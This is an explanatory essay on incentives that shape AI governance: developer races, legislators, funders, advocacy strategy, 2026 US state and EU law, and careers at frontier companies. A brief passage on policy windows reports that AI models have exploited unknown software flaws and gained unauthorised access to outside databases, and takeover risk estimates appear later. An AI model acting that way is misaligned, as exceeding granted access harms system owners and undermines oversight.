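# Organisational and incentive obstacles to influencing AI policy and industry practice

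## Who decides about AI, and what each is rewarded for

AI governance is the body of laws, agency rules and company policies that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of the current debate concerns frontier developers, the companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. People who think these companies take too little care can press for a law or try to change a company's practices directly. Both approaches depend on people who have their own jobs to do and who answer to others, such as shareholders, voters or a board of trustees.

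An incentive is anything a decision-maker stands to gain or lose by a choice, including money, votes, promotion, reputation and future job prospects. People also act on conviction, so incentives do not determine what anyone does, but they are a better guide to what a person will still be doing a year after news coverage ends.

### The companies and the people inside them

A frontier developer earns money and attracts investment by having a capable model early. Safety testing takes staff and computing time, and it can delay a release while a rival sells. Caution can also benefit a company financially, because an accident can bring lawsuits and drive customers away, but an accident is less certain than the delay. Executives can therefore want to slow down without doing so. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety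 research and institutions could catch up. The heads of rival companies soon voiced support, as the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. The obstacle they identify is that each firm may expect a rival to press ahead if it stops.

Investors share in the growth, and limited liability caps their loss at the money they put in. An accident that did damage worth ten times the company's value would cost its shareholders no more than one that bankrupted it. Employees often hold shares as well. They know more than any outsider about what internal tests found, but speaking up puts their salary, and perhaps their shares, at risk. Whistleblower protections in recent state laws are meant to lower that risk.

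### Legislators, agencies and states

Legislators need re-election, committee posts and allies. Preventing an AI accident does little to help them get these, because nobody sees an accident that didn't happen. Public worry about AI can change that incentive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll from the November 2026 midterm elections, in which AI and data centres weighed heavily on the choice of more than half of voters. That figure doesn't separate voters who fear catastrophe from those who object to a nearby data centre. The roundup also relays a report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions, which is a reason legislators can oppose such a panel even if they favour action on AI.

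A case from Utah shows how the pressures can conflict. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed a bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. The Republican White House wrote to the state's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the Senate. Four months after the letter, Fiefia defeated a sitting Republican senator with 69.5 per cent of the primary vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The result shows that a Republican could defy the White House on AI and still win a primary, but not that voters rewarded him for the bill.

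Much of legislators' contact with AI issues is through aides, who each cover many topics and choose which meetings and memos reach the legislator. Aides help their careers by passing on information that is quick to use and unlikely to embarrass the legislator. An unfamiliar warning about a danger some years away takes longer to use and is more likely to embarrass them.

Agencies turn statutes into practice. Their officials take the blame for disasters they miss and for useful products they delay, and they rarely have the staff to match the companies. McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the European Union's new team for overseeing AI companies had 38 people when it launched in July 2026. A strong regulator would face pressure from other groups as well as developers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*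 (2025) points out that AI threatens the economic interests of education, health care, finance, lawyers and the media. Some of these groups may want restrictions for reasons that have little to do with catastrophe.

State governments can move sooner than Congress and take the credit. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a panel in December 2026 at which Fiefia argued that states had stepped in because Congress had not acted. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, asked for one consistent national standard. Companies can get that through pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. States can also be penalised for acting alone. An executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and cut states with "onerous" AI laws off from part of a federal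 broadband fund, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

### Funders, researchers and advocates

Foundations and private donors pay for much of the independent work on AI risk. A good deal of the early money came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. No customer or voter tells a funder that a grant has failed, so funders rely on their own judgement and on what grantees can show them. A published report is much easier to show than a conversation that changed a legislator's mind, and a campaign that backfires can embarrass the donor.

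Researchers gain from publications, access to models and data, and the jobs that both can lead to. The field is small, and people move between its organisations. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) is a long report written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, on how California should carry out its AI law. By the time it appeared, one of its writers had joined Anthropic, two the funder Coefficient Giving and another California's Office of Emergency Services, while a member of its advisory group had gone to OpenAI. Such moves bring knowledge to the organisations that make decisions, but they also mean that a researcher who criticises a company or a funder may be criticising a future employer. This is a reason to check who paid whom, but it is not evidence that the report leans either way.

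An advocate's job is to persuade decision-makers or the public, whereas a policy researcher's is to find out what would work. Advocates need wins that their members or donors will recognise, and they need continued access to the offices they lobby. These needs can conflict. For example, publicly attacking a hesitant legislator may please supporters but lead the legislator to refuse the next meeting.

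### Two developers and one safeguard

In a collective action problem, each party does better by not contributing, though all would be better off if all contributed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) applies the idea to AI developers. When one company cuts safety testing to release sooner, the others face pressure to do the same, and all end up investing less in safety than they would prefer while their relative positions hardly change.

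An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen even among firms that want to avoid accidents. Two developers share a market worth 20, so each starts with 10. Adopting a safeguard costs a firm 2. If only one firm adopts it, that firm loses business worth 4 to its rival, whose product is faster or cheaper without the safeguard. Each firm without the safeguard adds an expected accident cost of 3 to itself and 3 to its rival, because an accident at one firm also damages trust in the other.

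| | B adopts | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts** | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 1, B gets 11 |
| **A skips** | A gets 11, B gets 1 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

Each company has 10 − 2 = 8 if both adopt the safeguard and 10 − 3 − 3 = 4 if both skip it. If only one adopts it, that company loses customers, pays for the safeguard and still bears the risk its rival creates, which leaves it with 10 − 4 − 2 − 3 = 1. The rival gains those customers and has 10 + 4 − 3 = 11.

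Firm A does better by 3 if it skips, whatever B does. It gets 11 instead of 8 if B adopts, and 4 instead of 1 if B skips. The same holds for B, so both skip and each gets 4, although each would have got 8 if both had adopted.

The advantage of 3 from going without the safeguard is what the firm saves on it (2), plus the market at stake (4), minus the accident cost the firm brings on itself (3). A penalty above 3 reverses the choice. Both firms then adopt the safeguard, neither pays the penalty, and both are better off than without the rule. This is why a company can sincerely ask for a law requiring a safeguard it would not adopt alone. The penalty has to exceed 3 on average, so a fine of 12 that a regulator manages to impose one time in four leaves the firm indifferent.

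Without a penalty, a firm would adopt the safeguard on its own only if the accident cost exceeded 6, the sum of the safeguard's price and the market at stake. The two firms together would benefit once that cost exceeded 1, because the safeguard costs 2 and spares each of them the expected accident. When the accident cost is between 1 and 6, the firms would gain from a joint safeguard that neither will adopt alone.

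The result depends heavily on 4 units of market moving to the careless firm. If less than 1 moved, adopting would be worthwhile. Some buyers do pay for reliability. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which competition generally pushes the firms that build products on a language model to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The company that supplies the model may still invest too little, because it does not collect the full value of the safety it provides. Frontier developers are such suppliers, so the finding is less reassuring about them than about their business customers.

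Liability for accidents also matters. If the law made a careless firm compensate its rival for the harm of 3 it causes, the advantage of skipping the safeguard would fall from 3 to zero. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that competition does not always reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome. The example also covers only the two firms. Including harm to the public would strengthen the case for the safeguard without changing either firm's choice.

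The firms also choose only once, whereas real developers face each other repeatedly. Suppose they choose every year indefinitely, and a firm that catches its rival without the safeguard permanently drops its own. Cheating then gains 3 in the first year and loses 4 in every year after. Keeping the safeguard is more profitable for any firm that values next year's income at more than three sevenths of this year's. If a firm can hide its cheating for two years before the rival reacts, that threshold rises to about two thirds.

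Fudenberg and Koh model this much more fully. Their two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, while safety advances at a fixed speed. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. An outcome is stable if neither firm gains by changing course alone. Only racing is stable when the risk is low, and only restraint is stable when it is high, much as in the example once the accident cost passes 6. At intermediate levels of risk, both are stable, and the outcome depends heavily on what each firm expects the other to do. Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide its internal progress builds a larger lead before its rival can respond. Rules that force disclosure may therefore help even if they require no safeguards.

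People may not behave as these models assume. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which two companies choose "safe" or "unsafe" in each round without knowing when the race will end. Choosing unsafe always gives a higher payoff in that round, but the harm comes later, through a risk that depends on how often the company chose it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that human participants responded to what their opponent had just done, and that those who lagged chose unsafe more readily. The participants did not have lawyers and a board, as executives do, but the finding still suggests watching the company in second or third place at least as closely as the leader.

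### Why a few companies organise more easily than the public

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that politics has a similar problem. A law benefits everyone it covers whether or not they worked for it, so each person has a reason to leave the work to others. One person's effort barely affects the outcome in a large group, and nobody notices if it is missing. In a small group, one member may have enough at stake to pay for the whole campaign, and the others can see who is not contributing.

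In another invented case, a safety rule would cost five developers $100 million each and be worth $10 to each of 100 million residents. The public's gain would be twice the industry's loss, yet a developer could sensibly spend millions to stop the rule, while few residents would give up an afternoon for $10. Olson thought large groups organise mainly when they can compel people to join or offer members something non-members do not get. In AI policy, a rich donor who cares a great deal can partly make up for the public's lack of organisation by paying for a campaign that benefits everyone.

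Concentrated interests sometimes lose. The political scientist James Q. Wilson later described how campaigners overcame opposition from an organised industry to win rules that benefited a scattered public, such as car-safety standards, usually with the help of a scandal or crisis. Olson's argument best describes who takes part in policymaking in ordinary years.

Turning up regularly is one path to regulatory capture, in which industry influence shifts policy away from the public interest and towards the industry's own. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that AI is prone to capture because the technology changes fast, the companies know far more than their regulators, and a few of them hold most of the resources. Officials who know they lack expertise ask people who have it, and those people have a stake in the answer. Capture doesn't require bribery, because a company can answer every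 question truthfully and still influence which questions officials think to ask.

People who warn of regulatory capture often fear opposite things. The experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) worried mainly that industry influence would leave AI with no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favours some goals over others. Critics of a government-backed slowdown, cited by Fudenberg and Koh, warn that it could chiefly protect established firms' profits. Both can happen, so a company's support for a rule proves little either way, and one has to ask what the rule would cost that company compared with its rivals.

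### When a policy window opens

If the usual incentives favour doing nothing, we need to explain why any AI laws pass. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon explained policy change in terms of three mostly separate streams: problems that people notice, proposals that specialists work on, and politics (elections, public mood and changes of personnel). A policy window is a short period when the three come together and a proposal can pass, provided that someone has one ready and is prepared to push it.

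The United States at the end of 2026 has many of the conditions Kingdon described for a policy window. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues note that AI models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. The midterms gave Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress. There is also a proposal, the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the most capable models. Lau and colleagues report that one of its two sponsors is rewriting it, so far without the other's agreement. A legislator who would gain nothing from an AI bill in an ordinary year may, for a while, gain from having one. However, Kingdon's idea is better at explaining past laws than predicting new ones, because only the passage of a law proves that the window was open.

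### The law in December 2026

According to the lawyer Tam in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, no federal statute in the United States yet imposes safety duties specifically on frontier developers; federal safeguards are largely voluntary, and the bills that would make them mandatory have not passed. The binding rules come from states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework (a written policy on which dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them), protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act brings similar duties from 1 January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois's law takes effect on the same day, but its framework and audit duties start in 2028, according to Davis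 Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In the European Union, the AI Act has banned certain practices, such as social scoring, since February 2025. Since August 2025 it has also required providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training content. The rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring now start only in December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices in August 2028, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Since 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026), the European Commission has been able to demand information from model providers, obtain access to their models and fine them up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

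## Deciding what to ask for when experts disagree

A policy window helps only people who have decided what to ask for. That decision is hard in AI policy because people who agree that the technology is dangerous often disagree about whether a particular measure would reduce the danger. A rule that slows American developers might give safety researchers time to catch up, or it might let a less careful company abroad take the lead.

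### Why a funder with money to spend held back

Luke Muehlhauser described the problem in 2021, when he led AI governance grantmaking at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder with roots in effective altruism. He was writing for longtermists, who hold that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Open Philanthropy had made grants in the field since about 2015 but had struggled to find enough work it considered worth funding, which Muehlhauser blamed on three bottlenecks.

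One was a shortage of people. He guessed that only a few thousand people in the world were primarily longtermist, and that very few of them had the interests, skills and experience needed for AI governance. Most of the grants therefore went to people who, as far as he knew, were not primarily longtermist.

A funder can still work with such people if it knows what it wants them to achieve. That takes strategic clarity, which means knowing well enough whether an intermediate goal helps or does harm. An intermediate goal is one, such as passing a particular law, that someone pursues because it should make a good final outcome more likely. After hundreds of hours discussing such goals with experienced colleagues, Muehlhauser reported very little consensus on which ones would even do more good than harm. These colleagues disagreed on whether faster AI progress raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe,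 and many policies look good or bad depending on the answer.

More research might have settled these disagreements, but Muehlhauser found it difficult to define projects that outsiders could do. How researchers approach a question depends on why they are asking it. An economist studying export controls on chips will probably look at trade and market share, while a longtermist wants to know how the controls change the odds of a catastrophe. The work was therefore left to longtermists, who were already in short supply.

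One reader with experience of helping governments plan for the long term replied that hardly anyone had tried. The reader expected serious work on intermediate goals to have produced published lists of candidates, scenario exercises and attempts to build consensus, but had seen very little of this. People at several research organisations had said that nobody was doing it. The reader had also found it fairly easy to name a goal that looked safe, which was to make sure that the people with influence over AI at a critical moment are well equipped to make good decisions. One policy that followed from this goal was to set clear lines of responsibility for buying military software.

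Muehlhauser answered that a fair amount of such work existed in private but had usually failed to convince anyone not already inclined to agree with its conclusions. Some people doubted even the goal of a better-informed government, often because they thought it wouldn't matter enough. Outsiders can't check private work, so the exchange didn't settle whether the questions were too hard or too little work had been done on them.

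### The search for agreement

Open Philanthropy later paid for one of the missing pieces, a list of goals with expert opinion on each. The think tank Rethink Priorities approached 229 people it believed to be knowledgeable about longtermist AI governance for its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (2023), and 107 replied. They said how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 intermediate goals. They also described their overall plans for getting through the arrival of very powerful AI, said when they expected it, and estimated the risk of existential catastrophe.

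Rethink Priorities at first gave the survey results only to people who asked for access. Anyone with the link can now open them, but readers must still follow a policy on what they may share. A funder choosing grants can use the results under that policy, but an advocate needs evidence that a legislator's aide can quote. A survey like this can show where informed people disagree but not who is right, and the replies date from October and November 2022, before ChatGPT brought AI to most legislators' attention.

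Experts agree more readily about what a careful company should do. For *New Survey* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about safety practices. The experts overwhelmingly supported assessing risks before release, testing for dangerous capabilities, outside audits, limits on how customers may use a model, and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. People who support all of these practices can still disagree about whether the law should require them or who should check that companies follow them.

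Muehlhauser himself moved towards specific demands in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (2023). He wrote that much had changed since his earlier account, and he listed a dozen substantial policy goals that he tentatively thought would improve the odds of a good outcome. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (2023) reproduces the list, which opens with export controls on frontier models and required security features on cutting-edge chips. He proposed these goals even though he thought the United States generally over-regulates.

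Researchers have since tried other ways of choosing what to ask for. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) ran a two-round Policy Delphi on AI governance in Europe with a panel of policymakers, researchers and non-profit staff. The reader who answered Muehlhauser had asked for this kind of exercise. In a Delphi study, experts answer questions, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again, which helps to separate real disagreement from misunderstanding.

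Others look for demands that people can support despite their disagreements. Fist, Khan and colleagues wrote *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026) in response to an open letter in which AI company employees asked governments to "pace" frontier development. People should be glad of a low-regret measure whether or not the more alarming forecasts come true. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, recommends working through a detailed story of how events might unfold and asking what a policy would do at each stage. He finds that some proposals that look great at first fail this check. Both methods can narrow a list of proposals, but they depend on someone imagining the right futures.

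### The claim that good proposals already lie unused

Jason Green-Lowe, who directed the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington advocacy group, thought people in the field were waiting for certainty they didn't need. In *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025), he argued that researchers had largely completed the abstract work a new field requires, and that good proposals lay unused because nobody had turned them into legal text or taken them to the people who could adopt them. He described eleven such proposals, which he called "orphaned policies".

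In 2020 GovAI, a research organisation, proposed a windfall profits clause, which would commit AI companies in advance to sharing out most of the profits from any AI that transforms the economy. The proposal included brackets like those of an income tax, but no wording that a company could put in its charter. Green-Lowe knew of nobody who had written such wording or asked a company to adopt the clause.

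Another is an antitrust waiver, a promise not to prosecute AI developers for meeting to set minimum safety standards. Competition law normally stops rivals from agreeing on changes to their business. Green-Lowe doubted that the companies greatly feared prosecution, but he thought the law gave executives a convenient reason to tell engineers not to pursue safety agreements. He thought a signed letter from the Justice Department would remove that reason. As far as he knew, no one had drafted the letter.

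CAIP also considered requiring frontier developers to carry insurance, but its staff never settled how much. They would have had to decide which harms a policy covers, how large a deductible to allow and what happens if the insurer goes bankrupt. These unanswered questions weaken the claim that enough research exists. They are less abstract than whether faster AI progress is good, but somebody has to answer them before a legislator can use the idea.

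Drafting a bill is a good way to discover what a proposal is missing. When CAIP showed its model bill to officials, they often asked which department would run the proposed new office. Its staff learned that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an obvious candidate, is not a regulator and didn't want to enforce anything. CAIP settled on a new office in the Commerce Department.

People still disagreed about what would help, even with a specific list. One reader, who admitted having no policy expertise, judged only four of the eleven ideas on the list clearly good, and thought one of those, the windfall clause, was not critical. The reader worried that insured companies might take more risks, and that easier visas for AI researchers might let in spies. The reader also argued that a field should produce more ideas than it drafts, because some will turn out to be harmful. Green-Lowe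 agreed, but objected to the field spending five or ten times as much time proposing ideas as drafting them.

Green-Lowe replies to Muehlhauser's doubts by arguing that before a company releases a model that cost a billion dollars, it should have to check with at least one other party, such as an auditor, an insurer, a regulator or a safety researcher with legal protection. He put the cost of a strict version at about $1 billion a year for the industry and $60 million for the government. A 0.1 per cent chance of preventing a billion deaths, with each life valued at $1 million, would be worth $1 trillion. That calculation works against the objection that the rule would help too little to justify its cost, but not against the objection that it is equally likely to raise the risk by 0.1 per cent, because the two effects would cancel out. It is hard to see how a second opinion before release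 would do harm, so his argument is strong for that rule, but it is weaker for the visas.

Green-Lowe was raising money for CAIP when he wrote, which gave him a reason to rate advocacy highly. Others have since moved towards his view. In a February 2026 survey of 59 people at a summit for leaders of work on existential risk, respondents chose advocacy and policy more often than technical safety research as areas that needed significantly more resources. The guests mostly shared an outlook, so this is weak evidence about experts in general. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* introduces a fellowship for developing "detailed, actionable policy solutions", which may supply some of the missing drafts, though each draft would still need someone to champion it.

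### Modest and ambitious demands

Advocates can ask for something a company will barely notice or for something that could change its business. The table compares four common demands.

| Demand | Cost to a frontier developer | Record by December 2026 | Value if it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of safety plans and incidents | Staff time, embarrassment, legal exposure for false statements | Law in California; similar New York duties start in January 2027 | Outsiders learn of dangers sooner, but the company may carry on |
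| Whistleblower protection | Little, unless it has something to hide | Law in California | Employees can report what outsiders can't see, if they choose to |
| A licence before training or release | Delay, and possibly a refusal | Not part of the California, New York or Illinois laws | A regulator can stop a dangerous model, if it can recognise one |
| A pause in frontier development | Lost sales and idle staff and computers | No law in the United States | Everyone gains time, provided rivals stop too |

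Modest demands have clearly done better so far. If Fudenberg and Koh are right that secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, modest demands such as disclosure also achieve more than one would expect from how little they require. However, a law that only requires disclosure will not stop a company that openly describes a danger and accepts it.

In *AI safety landscape and strategic gaps*, Dickens suggests an intermediate demand, making companies' published safety policies legally binding. Companies have sometimes failed to meet a requirement they had set themselves and then deleted it from the policy. Dickens expects this demand to be easy to argue for, but he doesn't think it is enough to prevent extinction. It could also backfire by giving companies a reason to promise less. He prefers a moratorium on frontier development, and wants campaigners to be able to explain how passing a bill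 would lead to humanity's survival.

Whether to prefer the ambitious demand depends on how much a campaign changes the chance of it being met. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, once put the chance of an AI takeover at about 45 per cent if companies continue roughly as they are, and at 7 per cent under a strong international agreement with enforcement and a slowdown. He has since said the reduction would be significantly smaller, and another researcher reads his newer figures as implying a risk of about 19 per cent under the agreement. On those figures, the agreement reduces the risk by 26 percentage points, so a campaign that makes it one percentage point more likely reduces the risk by 0.26 points.

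Suppose a disclosure law would remove only half a point. To achieve as much as the campaign for the agreement, a campaign for this law would have to raise its chances of passing by 52 percentage points. An ambitious demand can therefore be the better choice even if it will almost certainly fail. But if the campaign for the agreement improves its chances by only one in ten thousand, the disclosure campaign needs to raise the law's chances by just half a percentage point. Nobody has good estimates of these effects, and advocates who disagree about strategy often disagree about them without saying so.

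Public opinion offers some encouragement to those who favour ambitious demands. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters in June 2026, found that majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to a deregulatory approach. It also found that 86 per cent of respondents wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. However, respondents gave up nothing by agreeing, and the term "off switch" does not specify who could use it or when.

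A campaign for a pause might also help a disclosure bill by making it look moderate, which sociologists call the radical flank effect. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested this in *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022), with experiments on the animal rights and climate movements. They found that the effect came from radical tactics, such as property destruction, and not from a radical agenda, so advocates can't count on an extreme request alone to build support for a moderate one.

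### How a demand can do harm

Dickens briefly reviewed historical cases and concluded that weak regulation leads to stronger regulation more often than not, as it did with environmental protection. He also found cases where it did not, and a legislature that has passed a weak rule may consider the matter closed. State AI laws have become stronger so far. New York set a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California, and Illinois added audits. A weak federal law that pre-empts state laws would be more dangerous than a weak state law, because it could stop states from going further.

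The wording can also go out of date. CAIP's model bill identified frontier models partly by the amount of computation used to train them, and a more efficient method could produce a dangerous model below the threshold. The bill would have created an office to keep the threshold current. Green-Lowe added that a law that becomes obsolete in a few years still protects people until then. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who takes the prospect of superhuman AI fairly seriously, worries more about locking in a bad approach, partly because he doubts the government would regulate well. Much of this dispute is over how likely a catastrophe is while everyone waits for a better bill.

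A demand can also become associated with one party, which gives the other a reason to reject it whatever it contains. Green-Lowe considered this risk real but manageable. He recommended sponsors from both parties, staff of both persuasions and about four hours of training per person so that advocates stop comparing AI to global warming or Covid in meetings. These measures may keep advocates from causing offence, but they can't prevent a president from taking a side, as the White House did when it opposed Fiefia's Republican bill in Utah.

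The policy writer Anton Leicht has argued that a failed bill can make later ones harder to pass. If even California rejects a fairly minimal safety bill, legislators elsewhere may conclude that the case for it is poor. Green-Lowe replied that companies will oppose any serious bill whenever it is introduced, and that advocates learn to overcome opposition only with practice. He is probably right that waiting won't make the opposition disappear. But a defeat could still discourage legislators elsewhere, so advocates have reason to start where a bill has a good chance of passing.

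Dickens thinks some past advocacy backfired because campaigners stressed how important AI would be, which encouraged people to build it. He advises them to stress the danger instead. He is less worried about offending people, because his earlier research found that peaceful protests increased public support. He admits he has no direct evidence for milder forms of advocacy. People who watch a protest are also in a different position from an official who deals with the same advocate every month.

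The unilateralist's curse arises when any one of several groups can take a step that affects them all. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named it in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Each group may misjudge the step, and the most optimistic group acts, so the step can happen even when most groups rightly think it harmful.

Suppose ten groups consider launching a bill that would do harm, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of mistaking it for a good one. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. If they agree to act only when at least three of them are in favour, the chance falls to about 7 per cent. The rule need not block many good bills. If each group has an even chance of recognising a good one, at least three will do so about 95 per cent of the time.

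These numbers overstate how much a second opinion protects real groups, whose errors are not independent because they read the same research and talk to each other. Other groups may also have held back from making a demand for poor reasons, such as fear of upsetting a funder. An advocate who finds that nobody has made an apparently obvious demand should ask those groups why before making it.

### A short test for a demand

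Four questions will expose most of the weaknesses described above, and mandatory insurance for frontier developers shows how they work.

- Who decides? In the United States, states do most of the regulating of insurance, so a state legislature may be a better place to start than Congress. The advocate should be able to name the committee.
- What is the text? "Developers should carry insurance" is not yet a demand. The bill has to state which companies it covers, the minimum amount, the largest deductible and the harms that count.
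- Who pays? Developers pay the premiums and will pass some of the cost on to customers. Small companies may object more than large ones if insurers charge them more, so the advocate needs an estimate from an actuary before an opponent produces one.
- What if it is wrong? Insured companies might take more risks, as the reader of Green-Lowe's list feared. A high deductible would leave them with more to lose. The bill could also require a review after two years and let a regulator change the minimum without a new law.

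## Choosing where to work

People who know what change they want still need a position from which to push for it. A newcomer with a good degree, some technical knowledge and no contacts in the field could apply to a frontier developer, a government body, a research institute or an advocacy group. Her choice will affect what she knows, whom she can persuade and what she may say in public. It will probably also affect what she believes, because people's views tend to drift towards those of their colleagues.

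### The case for joining a developer

Staff at a frontier developer can know what the latest tests found, and what the next model can do, months before anyone outside. The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, which grew out of effective altruism, makes the case for working there in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide it revised heavily in August 2024. Safety researchers inside a company have stronger models, more computing power and more colleagues to work with. Someone who writes the company's safety rules can talk every day to the engineers who must follow them.

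A careful company can also influence its rivals. 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy helped prompt OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own safety frameworks within about a year. 80,000 Hours also has the impression that AI companies were instrumental in securing President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

The charity recommends safety research, some governance work, designing safety frameworks, and information security, such as protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. It tells readers to avoid most other roles, from building more capable models to sales, fundraising and human resources, unless they trust the company's leaders enough to want the whole business to succeed. Unlike a publicist, a security engineer probably does good even at a careless company.

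A newcomer also gains skills, contacts and a name that other employers recognise. Early in a career, these can matter more than what she achieves in the job. But governments and independent evaluators may worry about her past employer, particularly if she still owns its shares.

Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy after nearly seven years and joined Anthropic in November 2025, although he accepted much of the case against AI companies. He went to help write the document that sets out how Anthropic's model Claude should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits. He thinks a wiser world would forbid every company, including Anthropic, from building superintelligence with today's knowledge. But some developers would carry on whatever Anthropic did, and he feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines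 it without Anthropic. He also thinks he could do good there even if the company did harm overall.

### The case for staying out

Most work at a frontier developer speeds up the arrival of more powerful AI, which leaves everyone else less time to prepare. 80,000 Hours calls this argument very powerful. The argument applies even to some safety research. Engineers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to make models easier to control. The technique trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and it also helped make chatbots worth selling. The charity still guesses that much of this research reduces risk on balance.

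80,000 Hours is unconvinced by the argument that somebody else would take the job if the applicant didn't. The company offered her the post because it expected her to do better than the next candidate, and its high salaries and fast hiring suggest that it is short of good people. For the same reasons, she would be more valuable in a useful role, which makes it more important to choose the role well.

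Some critics reject even safety jobs at frontier developers. One contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum always answers no when software engineers ask about working at one. The contributor argues that most safety work there helps the company sell its next model or gives it an excuse to continue, and does little to solve the problem of how to control systems smarter than people. The contributor also argues that anyone good enough to get a research job there could do good research elsewhere. Another critic complained that 80,000 Hours' job board made OpenAI and Anthropic sound more careful than their records justified, to readers who often didn't know those records.

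The charity too has become more concerned about these jobs because of events since the guide first appeared (80,000 Hours and Koehler, 2024). The guide discloses that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity's largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president.

Carlsmith's essay drew a similar objection. One reader thought it amounted to a full justification for not working at Anthropic, and suggested that he could do more good as a lobbyist or diplomat working for an international treaty. Another answered that Carlsmith had weighed the objections differently. Much depends on whether a company will put safety first when that is expensive, and Carlsmith himself is wary of any plan that relies on Anthropic accepting crippling losses. A newcomer can check whether her own plan relies on the company giving up money for safety. Publishing a better way of detecting deceptive models requires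 little from management beyond permission, whereas stopping a dangerous launch would require executives to give up revenue at her request.

### How a developer's staff come to share its interests

Developers usually pay staff partly in shares that they earn over several years, so leaving early is expensive, an arrangement known as "golden handcuffs". *AI's Economic Reckoning* (Guggenheim, 2026) described many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon-to-be billionaires or owners of tens of millions. A rule that lowers the company's value also lowers their wealth. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 should eventually make it easier for staff to sell their shares, but unearned shares will still give them a reason to stay and keep quiet.

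Money is only one of the pressures on employees' judgement. 80,000 Hours warns that most managers who tell applicants about the good their company does will be sincere, but that the company selected them for believing it. It has also heard of companies steering applicants for safety roles towards other jobs. It advises staff to keep friends outside the company and to be financially and psychologically ready to quit. Carlsmith plans to live in a way that would let him leave comfortably, though he expects some pressure on his judgement to remain.

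### Speaking out and walking out

Before joining, Carlsmith agreed with Anthropic on what he could publish. He needs approval to write about his work there but can otherwise write freely, including about AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. A graduate with no reputation may find it harder to negotiate such terms, but she should ask what the publishing terms are before she signs.

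Some AI developers have restricted what employees can say after they leave. OpenAI used financial pressure to get departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, which barred them from criticising the company or revealing that the agreement existed. Those who spoke out risked losing their equity. OpenAI ended the practice in May 2024 after a public outcry. Anthropic also used secret non-disparagement agreements, according to Carlsmith, but has stopped using them and no longer enforces the old ones.

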